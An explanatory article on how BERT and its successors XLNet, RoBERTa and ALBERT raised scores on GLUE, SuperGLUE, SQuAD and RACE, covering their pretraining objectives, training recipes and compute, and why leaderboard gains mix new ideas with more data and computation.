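# How BERT and its successors moved many NLP benchmarks at once, and what that says about measuring progress

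## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the benchmarks that ranked them

Google researchers released BERT, a neural network for processing text, in October 2018. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Most systems of the time handled one task, such as judging the sentiment of a review or finding the answer to a question in a paragraph. BERT handled many, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported new best results on eleven tasks at once. Three successors raised the best scores on many benchmarks again during 2019: XLNet in June, RoBERTa in July and ALBERT in September. Each rise could have come from a new idea, from more text and computation, or from the way a team built its entry for a leaderboard (a public ranking of systems by score), and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

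### What a transformer does with a sentence

All four models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The models first split a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 in the larger version of BERT). The vector also encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design keeps track of word order.

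The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the network computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, which gives one number per token, and turns those numbers into weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form:

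Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, softmax is the function that produces the weights, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the products from growing so large that training slows down. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

In a transformer, a word's vector depends on the words around it. In "room and board", the vector for "board" can draw on "room", so it differs from the vector for "boards" in a sentence about nailing boards across a window. Older recurrent networks also passed information between words, but one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer relates all positions in a single step, which lets hardware do much of the work in parallel and makes it practical to train on very large amounts of text. The larger version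 of BERT has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### One network, many tasks

Before 2018, an NLP team typically designed a network for its task and trained it from random weights on that task's labelled examples. Teams commonly reused pretrained word vectors, but Howard and Ruder (2018) pointed out in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that these supplied only a network's first layer. The vectors also gave "board" the same numbers in every sentence, whatever the word meant there.

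Pretraining followed by fine-tuning carries nearly the whole network over to each new task. In pretraining, a network learns from a large body of unlabelled text by solving a prediction problem. BERT's main problem was to fill in hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, a team copies the pretrained network and continues training all its layers on the labelled examples of one task.

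BERT built on three systems from earlier in 2018. Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT pretrained a recurrent network on 103 million words of Wikipedia and fine-tuned it for six text classification tasks, cutting the error rate by 18 to 24 percent on most of them. ELMo combined a left-to-right and a right-to-left language model and supplied their outputs as fixed extra features to a system that researchers still had to design for each task. OpenAI's first GPT fine-tuned a whole transformer, but each token could draw only on the tokens to its left.

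Adapting BERT to a task adds very few weights. For a classification task with K possible labels, the only new part is an output layer of K × H weights, where H is the vector length. This layer converts the final vector of a marker at the front of the input into a probability for each label. With three labels, the larger BERT needs 3,072 new weights in addition to its 340 million pretrained ones. Question answering needs two new vectors, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. Fine-tuning any of the tasks took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single one of Google's cloud processors.

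One model can lift many scores because every task starts from the same pretrained parameters, so better pretraining gives all of them a better starting point. Devlin and colleagues showed this by training BERT in several sizes while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Going from 3 layers to 24 raised accuracy on a large inference task from 77.9 to 86.6 percent, on film-review sentiment from 88.4 to 93.7, and on spotting paraphrases from 79.8 to 87.8. The paraphrase task improved even though it has only about 3,600 labelled examples and nothing was changed specifically for it. Eleven records from one network are therefore closer to a single advance than to eleven separate ones.

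### The benchmarks

Benchmark builders usually divide their data into three parts. A system learns from the training set. Its makers use the development set to choose settings, such as how fast the network should learn, and because they keep the settings that score best, development scores tend to be too high. The test set is for the final measurement. On a leaderboard, the test labels are normally secret, and a team uploads its predictions to a server that returns the score. A team could still tune to the test set by submitting repeatedly, so some leaderboards cap the number of attempts. Devlin and colleagues made a single submission to GLUE for each size of BERT.

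GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is the most important benchmark in this history. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled it from nine English tasks that other researchers had built. They chose several tasks with little training data because they expected that a system could do well only by sharing knowledge across tasks. GLUE was therefore designed to reward the kind of model that arrived a few months later. The last column below gives the test scores that Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) reported for their entry in *RoBERTa*.

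| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Metric | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 67.8 |
| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy | 96.7 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 | 92.3 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the site Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 | 90.2 |
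| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 92.2 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail the other, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar genres | 90.8 / 90.2 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 105,000 | accuracy | 98.9 |
| RTE | Does one text entail the other? | 2,500 | accuracy | 88.2 |
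| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow if a name replaces its pronoun? | 634 | accuracy | 89.0 |

Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right. It misleads when one label dominates. In MRPC, for example, 68 percent of the pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 68 percent. F1 balances the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct against the share of true cases it finds. The Matthews correlation serves a similar purpose and is zero for uninformed guessing.

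In one RTE item, the text reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." This is true, since Reeve had a well-known riding accident, but the text does not imply it, so the correct label is "not entailment".

SuperGLUE followed in May 2019, after the top GLUE entries had closed in on a human baseline. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put out a call for tasks, received about thirty proposals and dropped those that were too easy for a BERT-based system or too hard for untrained people. Eight tasks remained: answering yes/no questions about a passage, judging whether a writer is committed to a claim, identifying causes and effects, answering questions with several right answers, filling in a missing name in a news story, comparing word senses, resolving pronouns, and RTE, which was carried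 over from GLUE. Five tasks use accuracy alone, and three average two metrics. In one cause-and-effect item, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the system must choose between the sun rising and someone cutting the grass as the cause.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, by paying online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. For "What causes precipitation to fall?" the answer is "gravity". The researchers assigned whole articles to the training, development or test set, so the test questions concern articles that are not in the training set.

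SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a human gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system returns "monsoon trough", the system scores zero on exact match. Both of its words are right, but the reference has four words, not counting "the", so F1 is about 0.67. Human annotators disagreed in the same way, and Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on the test set at 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1.

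In SQuAD 1.1, every question has an answer in its paragraph, so a system can pick the likeliest-looking phrase without checking that it fits. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph cannot answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, a plausible wrong answer. A system scores 1 on such a question if it declines to answer and 0 otherwise. The metrics are otherwise the same, but their baseline is much higher, because a system that always declined would score 48.9 on the test set.

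Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. It has nearly 28,000 passages and 98,000 questions. Each question has four options and the metric is accuracy, so guessing scores about 25 percent. One passage tells how Rowland Hill paid the postage for a girl in an English village and later proposed the penny stamp. A question asks where the first stamp was made, and the pupil has to infer "in England". Lai and colleagues found that 59 percent of RACE questions need reasoning within or across sentences, against about 20 percent for SQuAD.

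These benchmarks overlap. QNLI is SQuAD converted into sentence pairs. RTE appears in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, as does a set of pronoun puzzles, though in a different format in each. Four of GLUE's nine tasks are entailment tasks. A model that improves on entailment and on SQuAD will therefore set several records for what is partly the same skill.

### How the GLUE score is computed

For tasks with two metrics, the GLUE server averages the two, then it averages the nine task scores with equal weight. WNLI, with 146 test items, therefore counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. A single WNLI item changes the overall score by almost 0.08 points, while RoBERTa led XLNet by 0.1 points in July 2019, 88.5 to 88.4.

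The nine RoBERTa figures in the table average 89.5 (taking the mean of the MNLI pair first), but the official score is 88.5. They differ because QQP, MRPC and STS-B each have two metrics, and Liu and colleagues printed only one for each. To match the official score, the three unprinted metrics must total about 19 points less than the printed ones. QQP alone could account for most of that, since the best baseline in the original GLUE paper had an accuracy of 84.3 on QQP and an F1 of 63.1. Papers also differ in which metric they print. For the larger BERT on QQP, Devlin and colleagues gave an F1 of 72.1 on the test set, while Liu and colleagues gave an accuracy of 91.3 on the development set.

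Averages in papers can differ from the official score for other reasons too. The BERT paper shows an average of 82.1 beside an official score of 80.5. Its average omits WNLI and equals 82.1 only if the two MNLI scores count as separate tasks. Only the leaderboard's own score is safe to use for comparing systems.

### Capability gain and method gain

A statement such as "the new model beat the old one by eight points" does not separate capability gain from method gain. The capability gain is the rise in what systems can do, whatever caused it. The method gain is the part that comes from a new idea and remains when data and computation are equal. Suppose an old model scores 80 and a new one 88, but the old model reaches 86 when retrained on the new model's text with the same amount of computation. The capability gain is eight points and the method gain is two. The capability gain matters to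 someone who wants to use the system or forecast what systems will do next year, while someone deciding which idea to build on needs to know the method gain.

Leaderboards measure capability, as their rules show. The SuperGLUE leaderboard accepts any method, and entrants may use any public or private data except the test items and a few sources that would give answers away. GLUE was equally open about methods. Samuel Bowman, one of its creators, said in a 2020 talk that the organisers enforce no particular experimental design and leave that to the users (Bowman, in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*). An entry may therefore combine several models, as RoBERTa's did with five to seven per task. It may also use far more pretraining text than its rival, as XLNet did with nearly ten times as much data as BERT.

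People tend to credit better ideas for higher benchmark rankings. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE came to be treated as general markers of progress in the field. Wang and colleagues, who created the benchmarks, credited the gains on GLUE to larger models, more computation and more data as well as better designs, but they expected that significant progress on SuperGLUE would require substantive innovations in several areas of machine learning. Aßenmacher and Heumann compared the models closely in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) and argued that nobody can completely separate the contributions of architecture, training text and computing power in the published results.

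To measure how much of a new model's gain comes from its method, someone has to retrain the older model under the newer one's conditions, which leaderboards do not require. This takes a lot of computing power. One of Liu and colleagues' pretraining runs, not their longest, used 1,024 graphics processors for about a day.

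## What BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT each changed

The four models are all transformers that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. They differ in their pretraining objective (the prediction problem), architecture, training text, and training recipe, meaning choices like the number of training steps and the amount of text in each step.

### BERT: predicting hidden words

The usual language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a word's vector contains no information from the words to its right. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead" and a question about who the singer of Radiohead is. A left-to-right model computes the vectors for "Thom Yorke" without using "Radiohead", so a system that finds answers by scoring each token's vector is unlikely to choose the name.

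Letting every token attend in both directions creates a different problem, because the network can then see the token it has to predict in its own input. Blocking each token from attending to itself prevents this only in the first layer. After that, its neighbours' vectors contain information about it, and the token can get that information back by attending to them.

Devlin and colleagues took the answer out of the input instead, a method they called masked language modelling. For a sequence of 512 tokens it works like this:

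1. A program picks 15 percent of the positions at random, which is about 77 of the 512.
2. At 80 percent of the picked positions (about 61) it replaces the token with a marker that stands for a hidden word. At 10 percent (about 8) it inserts a random token from the vocabulary. At the other 10 percent it leaves the token as it was.
3. The transformer processes the altered sequence and produces a final vector for every position.
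4. At each picked position, an output layer turns the vector into a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the original token, averaged over the picked positions. Training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

If the program picks the last word of "my dog is hairy", the network receives "my dog is" followed by the marker 80% of the time, "my dog is apple" 10% of the time, and the unchanged sentence 10% of the time. It has to predict "hairy" in every case.

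BERT uses this mixture because the marker never occurs in fine-tuning, where the network processes ordinary sentences. If some picked tokens look normal, the network cannot identify which positions it will have to predict, so it needs a useful vector for every token. Random words replace only 1.5 percent of all tokens. The method is less efficient than left-to-right training, though, because BERT learns from predictions at only 15 percent of tokens instead of at every one.

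BERT also trained on next-sentence prediction at the same time. Each input contains two stretches of text, usually several sentences each. Half the time the second stretch follows the first in the source, and half the time it comes from a random place in the corpus. The network predicts which case applies from the final vector of the marker at the front of the input. For example, "the man went to the store" forms a true pair with "he bought a gallon of milk" and a false pair with "penguins are flightless birds."

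Devlin and colleagues added this objective because entailment and question answering depend on how two texts relate, and filling in missing words does not train that directly. Fine-tuning uses the same two-part input, with a premise and a hypothesis, or a question and a paragraph, as the parts. A learned vector added to each token marks which part it belongs to. The finished model judged 97 to 98 percent of the pairs correctly, so the objective cannot have been very hard.

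The large BERT has 340 million parameters. The base model has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and the team matched its size to GPT's so that the two could be compared. About three quarters of the pretraining text came from English Wikipedia and the rest from books. Liu and colleagues put the total at 16GB.

Training ran for one million steps, each updating the network's parameters once on a batch of 256 sequences. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. To save time, the team used sequences of 128 tokens for 90 percent of the steps and the full 512 for the rest. The large model took four days to train on 64 of Google's processors.

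### XLNet: predicting words in a random order

Yang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, found two faults in BERT's objective. First, the input contains mask tokens during pretraining but not during fine-tuning. BERT leaves a few of the tokens it selects for prediction unchanged, but the researchers argued that this does not fix the mismatch, because leaving many unchanged would make the task trivial. Second, BERT predicts the hidden tokens independently of one another, as if knowing one did not help predict the others.

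A left-to-right model has neither fault. Its input is ordinary text, and each prediction can draw on all the tokens predicted before it. For a sequence of T tokens it maximises

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The rule of probability behind this formula holds for any order of the tokens, so left to right is only one choice among T! (that is, T × (T − 1) × … × 1). XLNet's objective, permutation language modelling, averages over all of them:

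E [ Σₜ log p(x at position z(t) | x at positions z(1), …, z(t−1)) ]

Here z is an order drawn at random, z(t) is the position that comes t-th in that order, and E is the average over orders. Suppose a sequence has four tokens and the order is 3, 2, 4, 1. The network predicts token 3 with no context, token 2 from token 3, token 4 from tokens 3 and 2, and token 1 from the other three. Over many orders, it predicts every token from many mixtures of left and right context, as BERT does, but without any marker in the input.

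XLNet changes the order in which it predicts tokens, but each token keeps its position in the sentence. The network enforces the prediction order by setting the attention weights on tokens later in that order to zero. Shuffling the words themselves would not help, because fine-tuning uses sentences in their normal order.

Yang and colleagues compare the two objectives on "New York is a city". Suppose both models have to predict "New" and "York" from "is a city", and XLNet has drawn the order "is, a, city, New, York". The two objectives are then:

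BERT: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

XLNet: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

Suppose "New York is a city" and "Los Angeles is a city" occur equally often in a training text, and no other words come before "is a city". When both words of the name are masked, BERT can at best give "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each for the first word, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each for the second, so it treats "New Angeles" as exactly as likely as "New York". XLNet can learn that "York" is certain once "New" is known.

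This advantage exists only where BERT would have hidden both of two related words. BERT hides words at random, so when it hides one word, it also hides a given neighbour only about 15 percent of the time. In most cases, "New" would still be visible when BERT predicts "York".

#### Why XLNet needs two streams of attention

An ordinary transformer cannot learn from this objective. A left-to-right model always predicts the token one place to the right, but in a random order the next token could be anywhere. Suppose the sentence is "New York is a city", the context is "is a city", and the next token in the order is at position 1 in one case and position 2 in another. A standard network computes the same vector from the context in both cases, so it assigns the same probabilities to every word whether the correct answer is "New" or "York". BERT does not have this problem because its marker sits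 at the position to be predicted.

The vector used for the prediction must therefore include the target word's position but not the word itself, which would put the answer in the input. But the word has to be available as context when the network predicts later tokens, so a single vector per token is not enough.

XLNet computes two vectors per token. The content vector includes the word, as in an ordinary transformer. The query vector starts from a learned vector shared by all tokens, so it contains no information about the word. In each layer, it attends from the target's position to the content vectors of tokens earlier in the order. The network makes its predictions from the query vectors. The content and query streams use the same parameters, so the query stream adds computation but hardly any parameters. Fine-tuning uses only the content stream, which is a normal transformer.

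Training on every position of an order was slow because the first few predictions have almost no context. Yang and colleagues therefore had XLNet predict only the last tokens in each order, about one in six. That share is close to BERT's 15 percent, so XLNet lost the potential advantage of learning from every token. They also chose the targets in runs of one to five neighbouring tokens, which makes cases like "New York" more common.

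XLNet may not have escaped the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) point out in *ELECTRA* that it uses two streams in pretraining but only one in fine-tuning. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe another gap in *Pre-Trained Models*. XLNet has no information about a sentence's length in pretraining but does in fine-tuning, which a later model, MPNet, was designed to fix. BERT's original mismatch may have mattered little, since Clark and colleagues found that the mask token harmed its performance only slightly.

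#### New parts and more text

XLNet also took two techniques from Transformer-XL, an earlier left-to-right language model from some of the same researchers. The first is a memory for documents too long to fit in a single sequence. The network stores the vectors it computed for one segment and lets the tokens of the next segment attend to them. The second is relative position encoding, in which attention depends on how far apart two tokens are rather than on their absolute positions. When an input has two parts, XLNet likewise encodes only whether two tokens belong to the same part. It does not use next-sentence prediction.

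Yang and colleagues also trained XLNet on about eight and a half times as much text as BERT had, counted in subword pieces. They added a news collection and two sets of web pages to BERT's books and Wikipedia, filtering the web pages heavily to remove short or poor ones. The total came to 32.89 billion pieces, of which Wikipedia and the books supplied 3.87 billion and one web crawl almost 20 billion.

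Two tables that both list "XLNet" may refer to models with very different amounts of training. Liu and colleagues recorded the original June 2019 setup as 500,000 steps with batches of about 2,000 sequences. After RoBERTa came out, Yang and colleagues revised their XLNet paper and reported a model trained with RoBERTa's settings, including batches of 8,192. Training it took about five and a half days on 512 of Google's processors. They also trained a version on BERT's text with BERT's settings, which is the one suited to comparing the two models' training objectives.

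### RoBERTa: the same objective with a different recipe

Liu and colleagues, at Facebook and the University of Washington, repeated BERT's pretraining to measure the effect of settings that others had paid little attention to. RoBERTa has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, like the large BERT, and it learns by masked language modelling with the same 15 percent of tokens and 80/10/10 split. Liu and colleagues changed other parts of the training.

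RoBERTa does not use next-sentence prediction. Its input is consecutive sentences, packed together until they fill 512 tokens. Devlin and colleagues had reported that BERT's scores fell without this objective, but Liu and colleagues found that they held steady or rose slightly. Liu and colleagues suggested that the original test may have removed the objective but kept feeding the network two separate stretches of text, which makes little sense when the network no longer has to predict how they are related.

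**Masking.** For BERT, a program chose the hidden tokens before training began, making ten copies of the text with different tokens hidden in each. Training went through the text about forty times, so the network trained on each copy about four times. For RoBERTa, the program makes a new random choice every time a sequence comes up. This becomes more important as training gets longer, because the network would otherwise keep training on the same masked versions.

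**Sequence length.** RoBERTa trained on sequences of 512 tokens from the first step, without BERT's long phase of shorter ones.

**Batch size.** RoBERTa used batches of about 8,000 sequences, where BERT used 256. Averaging over more sequences gives a steadier estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so each adjustment can be larger, and many processors can share the work. Larger batches do not by themselves mean more computation, since 31,000 steps with 8,000 sequences process about as many sequences as one million steps with 256. But Liu and colleagues' shortest large-batch run took 100,000 steps, processing more than three times as many sequences as BERT's training, and their longest took 500,000, processing sixteen times as many.

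RoBERTa has a vocabulary of 50,000 text pieces built from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, while BERT has 30,000 built from characters. Using bytes lets the model represent any text, including symbols it has never seen. The change adds about 20 million parameters to the large model. Liu and colleagues did not expect it to improve results, because early experiments showed slightly worse scores on some tasks.

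**Text.** The final model trained on more than 160GB, ten times BERT's amount:

- BERT's books and Wikipedia (16GB)
- 63 million English news articles from September 2016 to February 2019 (76GB)
- web pages that users of the site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes (38GB)
- a collection called Stories (31GB)

The Stories collection is web-crawl text filtered to resemble Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles behind one of the GLUE tasks. Part of the additional text was therefore closer in style to a benchmark than a random sample of the web would have been. The new training data was both larger and more varied, so Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of size and variety.

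Apart perhaps from the masking schedule, RoBERTa's changes add no new idea about how a network should learn from text. The model is therefore a baseline for the others, because it shows how well BERT's objective performs with more text and longer training.

### ALBERT: fewer parameters and more calculation

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), at Google and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, looked for ways to make a network wider without adding so many parameters in *ALBERT* ("A Lite BERT"). Larger models had been scoring better, but a network's parameters have to fit in a processor's memory, and processors that train a network together spend time exchanging parameter updates.

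#### Factorised embeddings

A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix. In BERT these vectors are as long as the vectors in the layers above. With V tokens in the vocabulary and vectors of length H, the table has V × H parameters. That is 30.7 million for the large BERT, and it would be far more for a network with vectors of 4,096 numbers:

30,000 × 4,096 = 122.9 million

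Lan and colleagues argued that this is wasteful. The table holds what a token means regardless of context, which takes fewer numbers than a meaning that depends on the whole sentence. ALBERT stores a short vector of E = 128 numbers for each token and uses a second matrix, common to all tokens, to stretch it to length H:

30,000 × 128 + 128 × 4,096 = 3.84 million + 0.52 million = 4.4 million

This is one twenty-eighth of the size. The reduction grows with the network's width, because widening the network now enlarges only the small second matrix.

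#### One set of parameters for all layers

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its layers. Attention uses four H × H matrices, for the queries, keys, values and combined output. The small network that follows widens each vector from H numbers to 4H and shrinks it again, which takes another 8H² parameters. A layer therefore has about 12H² parameters, or 12.6 million when H is 1,024. The large BERT has 24 such layers, which hold 302 million parameters. The embedding matrix brings the total to about 333 million, nearly all of the model's parameters.

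ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so adding layers does not add parameters. The version with the same depth and width as the large BERT has 18 million parameters, compared with BERT's 334 million.

Lan and colleagues used the parameters they saved to widen the network. Their largest model, ALBERT-xxlarge, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, four times as long as BERT-large's. It has 235 million parameters, about 70 percent as many as BERT-large.

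Sharing parameters reduces what a network has to store but not the number of calculations, because each token's vector is still multiplied by the full matrices in every layer. Leaving aside the comparison of queries with keys, each token takes roughly 12H² multiplications per layer, where H is the length of its vector. That comes to about 0.3 billion for the large BERT (24 layers × 12 × 1,024²) and about 2.4 billion, eight times as much, for ALBERT-xxlarge (12 layers × 12 × 4,096²).

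In practice, the xxlarge model went through its training text about three times more slowly than the large BERT on the same number of processors. The slowdown was probably smaller than the arithmetic suggests because processors also spend training time exchanging parameters, and ALBERT has fewer to exchange. The ALBERT with BERT's depth and width ran 1.7 times faster than BERT, although it does almost the same arithmetic. Han and colleagues note that ALBERT is also slower in fine-tuning and in use. Its parameter count is thus a poor guide to how long it takes to train or run, and the "lite" in its name describes only its memory needs.

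#### Sentence-order prediction

XLNet and RoBERTa dropped next-sentence prediction, but Lan and colleagues replaced it in ALBERT. They suspected that the objective failed because it was too easy. A false pair in BERT's training combines text from two documents, usually on different topics, so the network can spot it by topic alone, without following how one sentence leads to the next. The network already learns a good deal about topic from filling in hidden words.

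In sentence-order prediction, the two stretches are always adjacent and from the same document. The program swaps them half the time, and the network has to predict whether they are in their original order. The topic is now the same in both cases. With BERT's own example, the network would have to work out that "the man went to the store" comes before "he bought a gallon of milk".

Lan and colleagues suspected that BERT's next-sentence prediction objective taught the network to recognise topics but little about sentence order. To check, they trained small ALBERT models on either next-sentence prediction or sentence ordering, then tested them on both tasks. The results supported their view. The model trained on next-sentence prediction scored 90.5 percent on that task but only 52.0 percent on sentence ordering, about what guessing gives. The model trained on sentence ordering scored 86.5 percent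 on its own task and 78.9 percent on next-sentence prediction.

#### The rest of the recipe

ALBERT hides single words and phrases of two or three words, such as "White House correspondents". It picks lengths of one, two and three words with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or about 55, 27 and 18 percent. A phrase is harder to fill in than a single word because the model can't use the phrase's other words as clues.

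Lan and colleagues trained their final models on BERT's text plus the additional text used for XLNet and RoBERTa, for up to 1.5 million steps with batches of 4,096 sequences. They also removed dropout, a common technique that switches off some of the network's values at random in each training step to stop it from memorising its training data. Their largest models were not memorising the data even after a million steps, so dropout was only limiting what they could learn.

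### Several changes at a time

Each new model changed several things at once. XLNet differed from BERT in objective, architecture, amount of training text and batch size. RoBERTa returned to BERT's architecture and its task of predicting hidden words, but it used ten times as much text, sixteen times as many training sequences and a larger vocabulary, and it dropped one of BERT's objectives. ALBERT then changed the network's width, how the layers use parameters, the masking, the sentence objective and the use of dropout, and it was trained for even longer.

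All three of BERT's successors took more compute (calculation) to train than BERT did. Clark and colleagues estimated each model's training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. By their figures, RoBERTa took about 17 times as much as BERT, XLNet about 20 times and ALBERT about 160 times. The XLNet figure fits the later run with larger batches. The table gives the largest version of each model, with parameter counts and compute from Clark and colleagues.

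| | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 | same depth and width; second attention stream in pretraining, memory of earlier segment, relative positions | same as BERT, larger vocabulary | 12 layers with shared parameters, vectors of 4,096, factorised embeddings |
| Objective | hidden words; next-sentence prediction | words in random order | hidden words, chosen anew each time | hidden words and phrases; sentence-order prediction |
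| Text | 16GB | 33 billion subword pieces, about 8.5 times BERT's | 160GB | BERT's text plus the additions of XLNet and RoBERTa |
| Sequences per batch | 256 | 2,000, later 8,192 | 8,000 | 4,096 |
| Steps | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 | up to 1.5 million |
| Parameters | 335 million | 360 million | 356 million | 235 million |
| Compute (operations) | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²² |

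## What the leaderboards recorded from 2018 to 2021

The best score on GLUE rose from about 70 when the benchmark appeared in April 2018 to 89.4 in September 2019. These scores are a sound measure of what the entries could do, since the test labels are secret, but they are weaker evidence of why scores rose, because the entries differed in training text, computation and construction as well as in ideas.

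The table separates single models from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models. The SQuAD 2.0 figures are F1 scores on the test set.

| Date | System | GLUE, single | GLUE, ensemble | RACE, single | RACE, ensemble | SQuAD 2.0, single | SQuAD 2.0, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | best system at GLUE's launch | 70.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | – | 59.0 | – | – | – |
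| October 2018 | BERT-large | 80.5 | – | 72.0 | – | 83.1 | – |
| June 2019 | MT-DNN | – | 87.6 | – | – | – | – |
| June 2019 | XLNet | – | 88.4 | 81.7 | – | 89.1 | – |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | – | 88.5 | 83.2 | – | 89.8 | – |
| September 2019 | ALBERT | – | 89.4 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| December 2019 | XLNet, retrained | – | – | 85.4 | – | 90.7 | – |

The launch figure comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Wang and colleagues later gave lower figures, 66.5 for a model that used ELMo and 63.7 for the best system with no pretraining beyond word vectors. For SQuAD 2.0, Lan and colleagues list XLNet's score of 89.1 for BERT as well, apparently by mistake. Devlin and colleagues reported 83.1 for BERT, 5.1 points above the previous best system.

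The GLUE leaderboard lists a single-model score for BERT but only ensemble scores for the later XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, so comparing BERT with any of those three means comparing one model with several.

On RACE, Lan and colleagues reported that ALBERT gained 17.4 points over BERT and 6.2 over RoBERTa, but both figures compare an ensemble of ALBERT models with a single rival model. Between single models, the gains are 14.5 and 3.3 points. Either way, the rise since 2017 is large, as the best system scored 44.1 when RACE came out that year.

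### A few base models under most entries

Other teams were building on BERT within two months of its release. When Devlin and colleagues listed the top SQuAD systems of 10 December 2018, they left out entries that used BERT as a component. Wang and colleagues plotted eleven GLUE systems from up to July 2019, and at least six of them are versions of BERT. One is Microsoft's MT-DNN (Multi-Task Deep Neural Network), which fine-tunes BERT on several tasks jointly.

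By 25 July 2019, most of the top systems on SQuAD 2.0 were built on BERT or XLNet, according to Liu and colleagues. The only single model ahead of RoBERTa there was XLNet with an added component called a verifier, which scored 89.9 against RoBERTa's 89.8. In October, Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* reported that systems derived from BERT held nearly every position on the GLUE leaderboard. Samuel Bowman told the magazine that Microsoft and Alibaba had traded first place week by week that spring.

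RoBERTa in turn became a starting point for further pretraining. *StructBERT* (2019) reports that its model's ensemble scored below those of XLNet and RoBERTa. To benefit from RoBERTa's larger training text, the team then continued pretraining the released RoBERTa model with two objectives of their own.

A long list of leaderboard entries can depend on a handful of pretraining runs. When a better base model comes out, teams switch to it and many scores rise together, so twenty new entries provide far fewer than twenty independent observations of the pace of progress.

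### The human estimates and when systems passed them

Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on GLUE by hiring crowdworkers, who practised each task on 20 examples with short instructions. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The human score overall was 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT-large.

The researchers called this estimate conservative, and the results support this. BERT beat the crowdworkers on three tasks, including identifying duplicate questions on Quora, where BERT's F1 was 72.1 and the crowdworkers' was 59.5. BERT had 364,000 training examples from which to learn which questions the dataset counts as duplicates, while the researchers found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels. On items where all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5. Expertise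 also affects the human score. Crowdworkers scored 66.4 on judging grammaticality (CoLA), while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. RoBERTa scored 67.8, between the two.

On SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, BERT scored 86.3. That is above the human score of 85.0 for one expert but below the 88.0 for five annotations combined, so whether BERT beat humans depends on how many annotators the human score combines.

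The GLUE organisers added human scores to the leaderboard in February 2019, and MT-DNN's ensemble passed the human estimate in June with a score of 87.6. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the human score as 85.1, but MT-DNN was above both that figure and the leaderboard's. On SQuAD 2.0, a single RoBERTa model had passed the human F1 of 89.5 by 25 July, but its exact match score was 86.8, against 86.9 for humans.

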